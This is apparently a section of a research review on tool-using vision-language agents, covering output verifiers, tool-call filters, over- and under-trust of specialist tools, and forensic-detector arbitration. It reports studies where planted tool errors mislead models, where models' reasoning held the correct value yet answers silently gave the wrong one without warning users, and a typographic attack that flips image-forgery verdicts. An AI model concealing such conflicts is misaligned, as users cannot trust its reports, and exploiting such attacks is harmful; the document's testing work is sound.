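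The earlier vehicle measurement shows why the verifier is necessary. The mask included a swimming pool, which made the area about 15 times too large, but it passed every fixed rule because the tool had run normally, the mask wasn't empty and the call was new. Only the verifier caught the mistake. A size limit for small vehicles might also have caught it, but a developer would have to write such a limit for every kind of object.

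### Effects on propagation and accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested the checks with GPT-5 as the central model, using the same tools and call limit throughout. The figures are percentages.

| Measure and set-up | EarthBench | ThinkGeo | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation, no checks | 95.5 | 93.4 | 96.8 |
| Propagation, all checks | 69.6 | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| Accuracy, no checks | 64.9 | 21.1 | 26.4 |
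| Accuracy, checks without the reliability score | 66.9 | 22.5 | 29.7 |
| Accuracy, all checks | 68.1 | 23.6 | 31.4 |

Propagation fell by 21.3 to 25.9 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 to 5.0 points. The gain was larger on a second ThinkGeo measure, which scores answers grounded in the image, rising from 24.8% to 32.6%. The smaller effect on accuracy is to be expected because only some tasks contain a wrong output. If a fifth do, as in Earth-Agent's runs, a 25.9-point fall in propagation affects about 5% of all tasks, and some of those will fail for other reasons.

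The size of the drop in propagation depends on the baseline. RSure-Agent without its checks had a propagation rate of 95.5% on EarthBench, while Earth-Agent, which also used GPT-5 and had no such checks, had a rate of 82.0%. Compared with Earth-Agent, RSure-Agent with all its checks lowered the rate by about 12 points. Each rate also covers a different set of tasks, because the checks change which calls the system makes. Even with every check in place, about seven in ten tasks with a wrong tool output still ended in a matching wrong answer.

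The ablation switches on parts of the system one at a time, except for the fixed rules and the verifier, which it switches on together. It therefore doesn't show how much the rules, which take little compute, would achieve alone. The reliability score then adds 1.1 to 1.7 points, or about three more correct answers on EarthBench, five on ThinkGeo and nine on TerraLogic.

Liu and colleagues adapted two other checking methods to the same system, and both did less well on EarthBench. One, CRITIC, lets the model answer first and then use tools to check and revise the answer. The other, from the earlier paper *Tools Fail*, has the model judge each output against a checklist.

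| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Mean seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64.9 | 90,454 | 460 |
| CRITIC | 66.9 | 148,562 | 610 |
| *Tools Fail* checklist | 65.3 | 125,322 | 557 |
| RSure-Agent | 68.1 | 107,860 | 477 |

RSure-Agent answered three more of the 248 questions correctly than CRITIC, so their accuracies are hard to tell apart. The difference in token use is clearer, since checking an output when it arrives took 27% fewer tokens than correcting a finished answer.

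RSure-Agent improved the scores of all 11 central models on CHOICE-420, a set of 420 multiple-choice questions about satellite images. The average gain was 5.7 points, ranging from 1.9 for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 13.6 for Qwen3.5-122B. These gains are relative to models answering without tools, so they reflect the combined effect of the tools and the checks.

Checking outputs one by one also can't reveal what is missing overall. One question asked for the average land temperature in the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the files covered only June to August. The system noticed the gap before its first tool call. It then correctly averaged the seven available images to get 314.02 K, and the verifier rightly accepted that result. The test required an answer, so the central model picked the nearest option, 314.56 K, but the correct one was 312.02 K. A system in real use should be able to reply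 that the September data are missing.

### One model in both roles

A separate context prevents the verifier from following the central model's earlier reasoning, but it doesn't change how the verifier perceives the image. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness on medical images with six small open-weight VLMs. Each model answered questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

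General leniency doesn't explain all of this. The researchers also had each model judge the other five models' wrong answers without knowing where they came from. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, a judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the question again didn't help much either, because the model made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time.

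RSure-Agent's verifier has an easier task in one respect: when it checks a vehicle mask, it can see the outline, and it isn't checking its own output because a separate segmentation model made the mask. But RSure-Agent's perception tool can also use a VLM to describe an image. If that VLM is the same model as the verifier, its mistakes are the kind the verifier is most likely to miss. GPT-5 is much stronger than the models in the medical study, but that may not solve the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own solutions and the most from checks by a different model family.

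RSure-Agent's repeated requests for evidence add to the risk because they give wrong outputs more chances to pass verification. At least one output failed verification in 569 of the 1,229 tasks. The verifier requested more evidence in 545 of these and went on to accept an output in 520. Only 246 of the 520 tasks (47%) ended with the right answer. If a verifier accepts 40% of wrong outputs and its decisions are independent, there is an 87% chance that it will accept at least one of four wrong outputs (the first and three follow-ups).

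The simplest change is to use a verifier from another model family, though Liu and colleagues didn't test one. Another is to replace the general question "Is this supported?" with a specific visual test. In Jin and colleagues' version, MirageCheck, a model that has accepted an answer solves the question again without seeing that answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh copy of the model answers that question without seeing either candidate, and the original answer stands only if this observation supports it. For the swimming pool, the question might be whether the largest marked region is water or a vehicle.

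MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, versus 58.9% for the best other method tested. Some of this reduction came from rejecting more answers in general. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, where chance is 50%. The method improves a poor judge, but not enough for a builder to rely on it alone.

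### Scores that share a task's outcome

The reliability score has a different weakness. Liu and colleagues judged calibration calls by the task's final answer instead of checking each output. If the answer was correct, every normal, valid call in that task counted as a success, and if it was wrong, every call counted as a failure. The calibration tasks averaged nine calls each, so one bad call could cause eight good ones to be counted as failures.

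Suppose a detector is always right, but another tool makes the final answer wrong in 40% of the tasks where both appear. The detector's score will settle near 0.60. A faulty tool's score can also rise when GPT-4o ignores its bad output or guesses the right option in a multiple-choice question. Each score measures how well tasks went when GPT-4o used the tool, so it also reflects GPT-4o's own mistakes. RSure-Agent then uses the same scores with every other central model.

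On questions about changes between two images, the dedicated change-detection mode scored 0.32, while general visual description scored 0.95. A builder would want to investigate this gap, because it could mean that the change detector is poor or that GPT-4o used it only for the hardest questions.

Using the shared outcome saves work because only the final answers need labels. Alternatively, people can label a sample of each tool's outputs, at least for tools whose outputs are used in measurements or diagnoses. The same formula then gives the reliability of the tool itself.

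### When a check does more good than harm

A check can also damage correct results. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of a step after a check:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

Here *c* is the share of errors that the check catches, and *r* is the share of caught errors that the system repairs. *f* is the share of correct steps that the check flags by mistake, and *b* is the share of those flagged steps that the attempted correction breaks. The formula treats steps as independent, as *p*ⁿ does, so it is better for comparing checks than for predicting accuracy.

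When each step is correct with probability *p* = 0.95, correct steps outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so even rare false alarms matter. A check might catch half of all errors, with 80% of those repaired. If it also flags 10% of correct steps and a fifth of those get broken, reliability rises only from 0.950 to 0.951, and a ten-step chain still succeeds about 60% of the time. If it flags only 2% of correct steps, reliability rises to 0.966 and the chain succeeds about 71% of the time.

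The published results for RSure-Agent don't report how often its verifier catches errors or raises false alarms, but they suggest that the verifier flags many sound outputs. At least one output failed verification in 72% of RSure-Agent's EarthBench tasks, while only about 20% of Earth-Agent's tasks on the same test contained a silent error. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems use different tools, and a failed verification can be a request for more evidence rather than a rejection. Still, the gap is wide enough that a team using this design should measure false alarms directly.

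A check that withholds answers instead of repairing them should catch more wrong answers than withholding the same number at random. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped a run after the second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld answers on 186 tasks for which correct values were available. The model had got 100 of these wrong without the monitor, while 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. The monitor did worse than chance partly because list numbering and parts of dates also triggered the number rule.

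A team can estimate all these rates before launch by planting errors in real tool outputs, such as a shifted mask, a wrong scale or a missing object, and mixing the altered outputs with untouched ones. The sample has to be fairly large, because if a check catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%.

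## When the central model believes a wrong tool or overrules a right one

Even with checks like RSure-Agent's verifier, some wrong outputs reach the central model, which then has to decide how much weight to give them. A VLM that takes in the image may already have its own answer. When a tool contradicts that answer, the VLM can mistakenly replace a right answer with the tool's wrong output, which is an *override*, or keep a wrong answer when the tool is right.

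Suppose a specialist answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, the central model alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, the numbers would be:

| | Central model right unaided | Central model wrong unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 720 | 180 |
| Tool wrong | 80 | 20 |

A central model that copies every tool output gets 900 cases right, one that ignores the tool gets 800, and one with perfect judgement gets 980. If a prompt tells the copying model to doubt its tools, and it keeps its own answer in a random fifth of the 260 conflicts, it corrects 16 answers but gets 36 others wrong, so accuracy drops from 90% to 88%. With these numbers, doubt helps only if the model is more than 2.25 times (180/80) as likely to doubt a wrong output as a right one, and a general instruction to be sceptical doesn't give it that ability.

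### How calls changed answers in the ToolGate tests

When Liu and colleagues probed Qwen3-VL-30B's answers before and after each tool call, they found that the calls spoiled almost as many answers as they corrected. To see how often faulty outputs caused the harm, they had a VLM judge 1,000 of the calls. The judge considered 802 of the outputs checkable against the image. In 309 of these cases, the output was wrong and the central model had been right before the call, and it switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). Two runs of the judge disagreed on 35% of the calls about whether the output was checkable or correct, so this rate is only a rough estimate.

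A controlled test gave a clearer result, using photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects. Instead of using a real detector's output, the researchers inserted a message about an object in the picture. The table shows the average probability the model then gave to "yes" when asked whether the object was visible.

| Prompt | True message: "detected" | False message: "not detected" |
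|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Told to distrust outputs that contradict the image | 0.991 | 0.461 |

Even with the warning, the model on average leaned towards denying an object that was there. The effect is much larger than one would expect from the 13.9%, probably because the false message directly contradicted the correct answer, while many real tool errors involve details that don't affect the answer.

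The test also can't show what harm the sceptical prompt might do when the tool is right. The object was always present, so the model's own view was almost always right and doubting the tool could only help. A builder also needs to test cases such as a small lesion that the detector finds and the VLM misses.

### Filtering calls before they run

Since the model couldn't reliably discount a bad output once it had read it, ToolGate decides beforehand whether a call should run at all. In principle, that depends on the call's *value of information*:

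VoI = P(final answer correct | call runs) − P(final answer correct | call skipped)

If a tool call raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 75%, its value is 0.05. A recorded run shows the outcome either with the call or without it, but not both, so nobody can calculate this value directly from past cases.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained the filter on a substitute measure, which counted a past call as worth running only if it turned a wrong choice into a right one and the final answer was also right. The filter is a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Its inputs are a numerical summary of the text so far, the tool's name, the step number and whether the same tool has already run. It doesn't use the image or the tool's output. If the estimated probability that a call is worth running is below 0.5, the call is skipped and the central model receives a message saying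 so.

| Set-up | Accuracy (%) | Token cost (%) | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, no filter | 70.8 | 100 | 2.73 |
| Filter trained on other questions | 71.2 | 64 | 1.00 |
| Filter trained on the test benchmarks | 72.5 | 67 | 1.02 |
| The same, using only the tool's name | 72.1 | 75 | 1.34 |
| Prompt to use tools sparingly | 69.8 | 99 | 2.40 |
| Model judges the worth of each call itself | 60.0 | 126 | 5.88 |
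| Qwen3-VL-235B, no filter | 75.2 | 100 | 1.34 |
| Filter trained on other questions | 75.3 | 69 | 0.20 |

The saving of about a third in tokens is well supported, and the filter takes under 10 milliseconds to run. The accuracy gain is less certain. The published counts imply that the filter behind the 72.5% result trained on nearly every question in four of the five test benchmarks, so it may have learned some of those questions. The same kind of training lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.3 points.

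When the central model had to decide for itself whether each call was worthwhile, it made more than twice as many calls and its score fell by almost 11 points. Filtering by the tool's name alone worked nearly as well as the full filter, so a developer could start by measuring which tools help on which questions and removing the rest.

The training labels are seriously flawed for systems that measure things. To find a vehicle's area, a model needs one tool to produce a mask and another to count its pixels. The mask alone doesn't change the model's answer, so the segmentation call would be labeled as not worth running, and a filter trained on such labels could learn to skip it. The problem doesn't show up on these benchmarks because they hardly require tools. With a stricter threshold, the larger model made one call per 20 questions and lost less than a point. The filter also can't stop a wrong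 output from a call that was worth making.

### Planted errors in search, summaries and code

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested over-trust more broadly, with 14 models and three non-visual tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a tool that ran the central model's own code on arithmetic problems. They altered only the part of each result that mattered for the answer, for example by replacing Germany's chancellor with a former one or multiplying a number by a hidden factor.

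The *adoption rate* is how often the planted error appeared in the final answer when the tool delivered it. The *override rate* is the same measure, limited to items that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool. The table gives averages for plausible errors, as percentages.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
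| Web search | 54.7 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Document summaries | 28.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Code | 85.3 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

High adoption can be reasonable, because a model that doesn't know a fact has good reason to use a search result. The override rates are the problem, especially for code, where the models could do most of the calculations themselves. The rates for code ranged from 4.7% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano.

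Models were much more likely to adopt a false result when it was plausible. They adopted a false number 56.3% of the time when it had the right sign, compared with 14.7% when the sign was reversed. They still adopted an unrelated search answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, 12.6% of the time. A specialist's errors are often plausible, like a mask that is a third too large, and a simple range check won't catch those.

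Stronger models did better, but on 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted 49–59% of the plausible errors and gave up 33–40% of the answers they had got right in a single attempt without search. These rates are uncertain because there were so few questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, the 95% interval for the override rate is 14% to 55%.

### Right values in the trace, wrong values in the answer

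Some models reported a wrong value even when their reasoning mentioned a conflict or contained the correct value. Qwen3-30B-Think, which shows its full reasoning, adopted a false number from the code tool in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and contained the correct value in 259, but none of the answers included a warning to the user. The larger Qwen3-235B-Think adopted a false number in 173 runs. Its reasoning contained the correct value in 111 of them, and 12 answers included a warning.

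Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the search and code answers that repeated a planted error included a warning, or 1.5% if Muse-Glimmer-30B is excluded. So a person who reads only the answer will rarely learn of a conflict. Where full traces are available, a program could search them for mentions of conflicts and send those cases to a person, although correct runs may also mention conflicts and cause false alarms.

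Six models adopted a wrong number 40.2% of the time when their own code tool returned it, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied it in the question. Search results and summaries showed no such gap. The models also had no tool when the user supplied the number, so the source was not the only difference. Still, a team that tests its central model by pasting tool outputs into a prompt may greatly underestimate how much the model over-trusts its tools.

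### A classifier that the model simply copied

Of these tests, *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) uses the tool most like a specialist model. The task was to sort research papers into 40 subjects. The tool, a classifier trained on the papers' text and citations, returned a label with a confidence score. In a separate call, it could also return a warning score meant to flag papers it was likely to get wrong.

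Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the classifier 97.6–99.2% of the time. In 83% of cases it made exactly one call, which retrieved the label but not the warning score. Agreement was 60% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 97% for one with 3 billion, so within this family of small models, the more capable ones copied the classifier more often.

Copying was a fairly sensible policy here, because the classifier was much more accurate than the model working from the text alone. But on papers that shared a subject with most of their linked papers, looking up the linked papers' subjects gave 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for the classifier, and the model still copied the classifier's label. Choosing the best method for each paper would have raised overall accuracy from 48% to 66%.

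Wang and Vemuri couldn't find a rule that captured much of this gain. A simple rule helped on those papers but hurt on the others, and overall accuracy fell slightly. They estimate that any rule based on the usual signs of uncertainty, such as the classifier's confidence, could recover at most about a third of the gap. A wrapper should return a warning in the same output as the label, since the model may never request it separately, though the model might not use the warning even then.

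### Remedies for over-trust

Yang and colleagues tried adding three instructions to the prompt with six models. "Compare" was to check a tool's result against the model's own knowledge, "verify" was to look for independent evidence when the two conflicted, and "disclose" was to report conflicts to the user. The table gives the change in percentage points on the same items.

| Instruction | Search: accuracy, tool right | Search: adoption, tool wrong | Summaries: accuracy, tool right | Summaries: adoption, tool wrong | Code: accuracy, tool right | Code: adoption, tool wrong |
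|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −3.3 | −5.3 | −4.5 | −9.8 | +0.2 | −9.0 |
| Verify | −0.1 | −4.0 | +1.8 | −4.0 | +0.1 | −9.8 |
| Disclose | −0.9 | −2.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −1.6 |

For search, "compare" lowers accuracy by 3.3 points when the results are right and raises it by at most 5.3 when they are wrong. It therefore helps overall only if more than about 38% of results are wrong, and few teams would keep a search tool that unreliable. Most of the drop came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. It also encountered the planted errors in only about half of its runs, down from 90%, which suggests that it often skipped the search.

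"Verify" had almost no downside, and the test probably understates its benefit, because every new search returned the same planted answer. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), later searches could return good evidence. On questions that required several searches, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 when the results were correct, 22.3 when they contained no evidence and 4.7 when they were persistently misleading. It scored 39.1 when only the early results were misleading. A vision system should verify with a different segmenter or a closer crop, since rerunning the same tool will often repeat the mistake.

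Those figures also show that rejecting a bad result helps only so much, because the model falls back on its own answer, which scored 22.3 at best in this case. Zhang and colleagues found that prompting models to be sceptical brought only modest gains, and that rejection helped only when the fallback was reliable. The fallback is often unreliable for measurements from images. In the CT benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B barely beat guessing when it measured from the image alone. If such a model rejects a tool's volume measurement, it should report that it has no reliable measurement instead of estimating one from the image.

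The other remedies that Yang and colleagues tested were weaker or harder to use:

- **Reliability labels.** Marking every search result "low" reduced adoption by 4.0 points, and marking it "high" made almost no difference. Adoption was still about 70% with the "low" label.
- **Further training.** Training on pairs of answers, with the one that resisted the error marked as better, cut adoption by 4.7 points for Qwen3-30B and by less for two other models. Training on examples of successful tool use backfired for GPT-OSS-20B, which adopted 12 points more errors and lost 11 points of accuracy with correct results.
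- **Changing internal activations.** A small classifier could tell accepted false numbers from accepted true ones almost perfectly by reading the models' internal activations. Shifting the activations in the matching direction lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with wrong results from 23% to 29%. In Gemma-4-31B, the same method lowered that accuracy from 17% to 7%.

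### Mathematics models that ignored the right result

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found that open-weight models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python can overrule correct results from their code. In one example, a model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18.

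The researchers had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the reasoning and the code's result, and in more than half of these conflicts, the model that wrote the solution kept to its reasoning. Cases in which the code had been right made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four sets of problems.

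Their remedy estimates how confident the model was while it wrote the code. At each of the *n* tokens in the code, they take the highest probability that the model gave to any token, *p*ᵢ, and calculate the geometric mean:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If *C* is at least 0.96, the system inserts an instruction for the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider the code or the model's reasoning. In a 50-token program with two tokens at probability 0.5 and the rest at 0.99, *C* is 0.963. A third token at 0.5 lowers it to 0.950, below the threshold.

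Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models without extra training. The gains were uneven, and for SimpleTIR-7B about two-thirds of the improvement came from one of the five test sets.

The method doesn't transfer easily to specialist tools. *C* reflects how sure the model was of its own code, and a correct program gives a correct result. But a request to outline a tumour is short and easy to write, so the model may be certain of every token in the call even when the tool returns a wrong mask.

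Asking a VLM for a confidence score is a poor substitute. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in what it saw barely responded to changes in its written reasoning in 64–73% of cases. Training meant to make the scores more accurate raised that share to 70–79%.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Much of the contrast arises because each study could detect only one kind of failure, so the same model could do badly in both. Yang and colleagues planted errors, so every failure they counted was over-trust. The 15% figure from Xu and colleagues covers only wrong answers where the tool was right, which makes every failure in it under-trust.

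The models and tasks also differ. The mathematics models had been trained to reason at length, so they have a competing answer before the code runs. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B adopted 39.4% of the code tool's plausible errors, compared with 52.2% without it. Prompts may have contributed too. The prompt for the SimpleTIR models stated that they could choose whether to believe the code's result, but the prompt for another family did not include this statement.

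Self-written code can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used it. But the arithmetic problems needed only one operation, so the program was unlikely to be wrong. In a harder problem, the code may run correctly but use the wrong method, so the model has more reason to doubt the result.

The type of tool may matter as well. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a 3-billion-parameter language model's confidence on questions it got wrong. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training with web search. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 to 0.89 after training with code, which is still far too high for wrong answers. These results come from a single small model.

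A vision specialist is probably more like search or Wang and Vemuri's classifier than like a calculator, because the central model can't redo a segmentation the way it can redo a sum. The central model is therefore more likely to trust a wrong output than to reject a right one. Meissa, for example, accepted a mask of tissue that wasn't there. The failure analysis of OpenVLHarness supports this, since few failures came from correct outputs that the central model ignored or couldn't use.

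A team can measure both faults on its own system with labelled images. For each image, it needs the central model's answer without the tool, the tool's output and the final answer. It can then calculate the override rate from the cases where only the model's own answer was right, and how often the model ignores correct tool output from the cases where only the tool was right. At the accuracies in the opening example, collecting 100 cases of the rarer kind would take about 1,250 images.

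### Misleading text inside an image

Someone can also mislead a central model by adding text to an image, because VLMs read words in pictures and a false claim about the image can change their judgement of it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection*, measured this effect in models deciding whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong on one set of images, using the most effective misleading addition for each model and direction. The figures for random words are in brackets.

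| Model | Real photos judged fake | AI images judged real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5 (6.7) | 57.8 (3.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.4 (8.9) | 40.2 (6.9) |
| Ivy-xDetector, a specialised VLM | 23.9 (0.2) | 77.5 (21.5) |
| Veritas++, a specialised VLM | 30.2 (1.8) | 78.6 (25.4) |

Reasoning before answering made the models more vulnerable to manipulation in 42 of 48 comparisons, and larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. The models judged the pictures without tools, so a forensic system that instructs its central model to favor its own judgment over its detectors' results could be easier to manipulate this way.

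Lee and colleagues found no reliable defence. Compressing or shrinking the images increased the share of wrong verdicts, partly because the images became harder to judge. Ignoring all text isn't a general solution because, as *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) points out, robots and vehicles have to obey stop signs and warning labels. In image forensics, where a written claim proves nothing about a picture's origin, a system could blank out any text it finds, ask for a second verdict and send the image to a person if the two verdicts differ. That would need testing first, because blanking also removes pixels that may contain evidence of editing.

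## Settling disagreements among specialists

When specialists disagree, the central model has to choose which to rely on, a task known as *arbitration*. Image forensics is a good field for studying arbitration because most detectors target a single kind of manipulation, and nobody knows in advance which kind, if any, an image contains.

### Why accurate detectors contradict one another

A face-swap detector learns to separate real faces from swapped ones, but this training doesn't determine how it will score a picture without a face. In *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on an authentic photograph of zebras, where a score above 0.5 counts as a report of manipulation.

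| Detector | What it targets | Score for the zebras |
|---|---|---|
| ClipSID | Wholly AI-generated images | 0.122 |
| D³ | Wholly AI-generated images | 0.291 |
| Effort | Manipulated faces | 0.699 |
| ForensicsAdapter | Manipulated faces | 0.585 |
| RADAR | Inpainting by diffusion models | 1.000 |
| NFA-ViT | Inpainting by diffusion models or GANs | 0.399 |
| TruFor | Inpainting, splicing and copy-move | 0.531 |

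Inpainting fills in a region of an image, here with an image generator that is either a diffusion model or a generative adversarial network (GAN). Splicing pastes in part of another image, and copy-move duplicates part of the same image. Four of the seven detectors, including both face detectors, raised a false alarm.

The detectors' scores share a range, but a 0.7 from one may indicate a very different chance of manipulation than a 0.7 from another. RADAR averages the most suspicious 1% of pixels in its map, so a small patch is enough to produce a score of 1.0. ClipSID returns a signed number, −1.97 for the zebras, which the system converts to 0.122.

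*Calibration* is meant to fix this. It uses labelled images to adjust each detector's scores so that, for example, about 70% of images scored 0.7 are manipulated. The adjustment holds only for similar images with a similar share of fakes. In *EvoGuard*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the outputs of four detectors of AI-generated images on unfamiliar data. Balanced accuracy was 89.6% with the detectors' own confidence values but 82.5% with calibrated scores. One possible reason is that 5,000 of the 8,000 images in their training set were fake, which would push scores calibrated on that set towards "fake".

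### Numerical fusion and what it needs to know

Score fusion is the classical way to resolve such conflicts. *A Framework for Decision Fusion in Image Forensics Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Fontani, Bianchi and colleagues, 2013) presents a fusion rule that allows for doubt. Each tool checks for a trace, such as a sign of double JPEG compression, and divides a total belief of 1 among "present", "absent" and "either". If a tool has a reliability of 0.85, the rule multiplies its belief in "present" and "absent" by 0.85 and moves the rest to "either".

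Suppose that tool has no doubt that a trace is present, while another tool, with a reliability of 0.40, has no doubt that it is absent. After the adjustment, the first tool's beliefs are 0.85 for "present" and 0.15 for "either", and the second's are 0.40 for "absent" and 0.60 for "either". The rule multiplies every pair of beliefs. The product of the contradictory pair is the conflict:

*K* = 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34

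It then discards that part and rescales the rest:

- present = 0.85 × 0.60 / (1 − *K*) = 0.77
- absent = 0.15 × 0.40 / (1 − *K*) = 0.09
- either = 0.15 × 0.60 / (1 − *K*) = 0.14

The unreliable tool's objection lowers belief in the trace only from 0.85 to 0.77. An ordinary average of a full "yes" and a full "no" would be 0.5.

To use this rule, a developer needs to know four things in advance:

- **How to read each score.** Fontani and colleagues drew a curve for each tool that converts its score into belief and doubt.
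- **Which traces can occur together.** In their test, only five of the eight combinations of three traces were possible.
- **How reliable each tool is on this kind of image.** *The Watchful Forensic Analyst* (2013) gives reliabilities from 0.65 to 1.00 for different ranges of one image characteristic.
- **Whether the tools are independent.** Counting the same evidence twice raises a belief of 0.85 to 0.98.

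The last condition is hard to meet with modern detectors. Effort and ForensicsAdapter both build on CLIP, a general image encoder. Both raised false alarms on the zebras and on an authentic photograph of a cow, with scores of 0.83 and 0.95. When they agree about a real face, the second score adds less evidence than it appears to.

Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) point out in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the rescaling step is also controversial. If two tools with reliabilities of 0.85 contradict each other, the rule gives 0.46 for "present", 0.46 for "absent" and 0.08 for "either". Each tool started with 0.15 for "either", so the combined result looks less doubtful even though the tools disagree. The conflict shows only in *K*, which is 0.72. Zadeh and Ralescu argue that some contradictory evidence can't be combined at all.

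The method works fairly well when a developer has the required knowledge. Fontani and colleagues tested five tools on 140 images, half of them forgeries that students had made by hand. They scored detection at false-alarm rates of up to 30%, where 1 is perfect. Their rule scored 0.745, a trained classifier 0.631 and the best single tool 0.559. On synthetic forgeries like those in the training data, the rule and the classifier scored about the same (0.924 and 0.921). But when the researchers left one type of forgery out of the training data, the classifier's accuracy on that type fell from 77.2% to 18.7%.

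### One auditor per detector and one judge

Li and colleagues replaced the fusion rule with VLMs that read the scores, the image and a tool card for each detector. This is the content of the card for TruFor:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Splicing, copy-move and inpainting, including inpainting by diffusion models |
| Classes of attack | Diffusion inpainting; GAN or traditional inpainting; splicing and copy-move |
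| Threshold | 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1; higher means more likely tampered |
| Reading the score | A low score doesn't rule out tampering if the map has a concentrated hot region in a plausible place |
| Reading the map | Left: the image with the map on top. Right: the map alone, with red for likely manipulated and blue for untouched |

After all seven detectors have run, a separate *auditor* examines each detector's output. It first checks whether the image contains the kind of content that the detector targets. If not, it discards the output regardless of the score. If so, it checks whether the score is clear of the threshold and whether any map marks a plausible edit. The *judge* then receives the image, the remaining outputs and the auditors' reasons. Its prompt tells it to inspect the image, list the conflicts and consider how each detector might be wrong before deciding. If it finds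 a manipulation, it must also name the detector whose evidence was decisive.

For the zebra photograph, the auditors discarded both face detectors and kept the other five tools. The judge correctly classified the photograph as authentic despite RADAR's score of 1.0. It noted that RADAR's highlighted regions followed the stripes, that TruFor's were on a different zebra, and that NFA-ViT had found nothing.

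The auditors were less consistent than this result suggests. One kept RADAR's score of 1.0 for the authentic cow image because the map covered the whole animal, which the auditor considered a coherent object. In a face-swap case, another discarded the same score because the map covered almost the whole person. The auditors also kept TruFor's score of 0.531 in the zebra case but discarded NFA-ViT's 0.512 for the cow. The card doesn't list how often a detector raises false alarms or on which images, so the auditors had to guess.

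### Six configurations on unfamiliar images

Li and colleagues compared six versions of the system. The table gives percentages for 100 authentic images and 100 manipulated ones (20 of each of five kinds), all from outside the detectors' training and evaluation data. Gemma is Gemma-4-26B, an open-weight VLM.

| Configuration | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images cleared | Overall accuracy | Right detector named |
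|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score fusion, no VLM | 100 | 7 | 53.5 | 61 |
| One Gemma agent that audits and judges | 96 | 37 | 66.5 | 70 |
| Gemma auditors and judge, no guidance on conflicts or false alarms | 98 | 39 | 68.5 | 77 |
| Full framework, GPT-4o | 99 | 28 | 63.5 | 63 |
| Full framework, Gemma | 95 | 47 | 71.0 | 74 |
| Full framework, Gemma auditors and GPT-5 judge | 86 | 82 | 84.0 | 72 |

Manipulated images were easy to catch, and nearly all the difficulty was in clearing authentic ones. Fusion did so badly because it labeled an image manipulated if even one detector scored above 0.5. With seven independent detectors, an average false-alarm rate of 32% would be enough to flag 93% of authentic images. This rule uses no reliabilities, no doubt and no table of compatible traces, so its failure is little evidence about the method of Fontani and colleagues, which the study did not test.

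Li and colleagues credit the separate auditors with a gain of about 10 points on authentic images (from 37% with a single agent to 47%) and the guidance in the judge's prompt with 8 (from 39% without it to 47%). These gains can't be added together because both comparisons end at the same full framework. The size of the auditing effect is also unclear, because the study lists the single agent as lacking the guidance too, although that agent's published prompt contains much of it. If the agent did lack the guidance, auditors alone added only two points. On familiar images, each comparison showed a gain of 10 to 12 points, so the auditors and guidance together probably help, but with about 100 authentic images in each set, their individual contributions remain uncertain.

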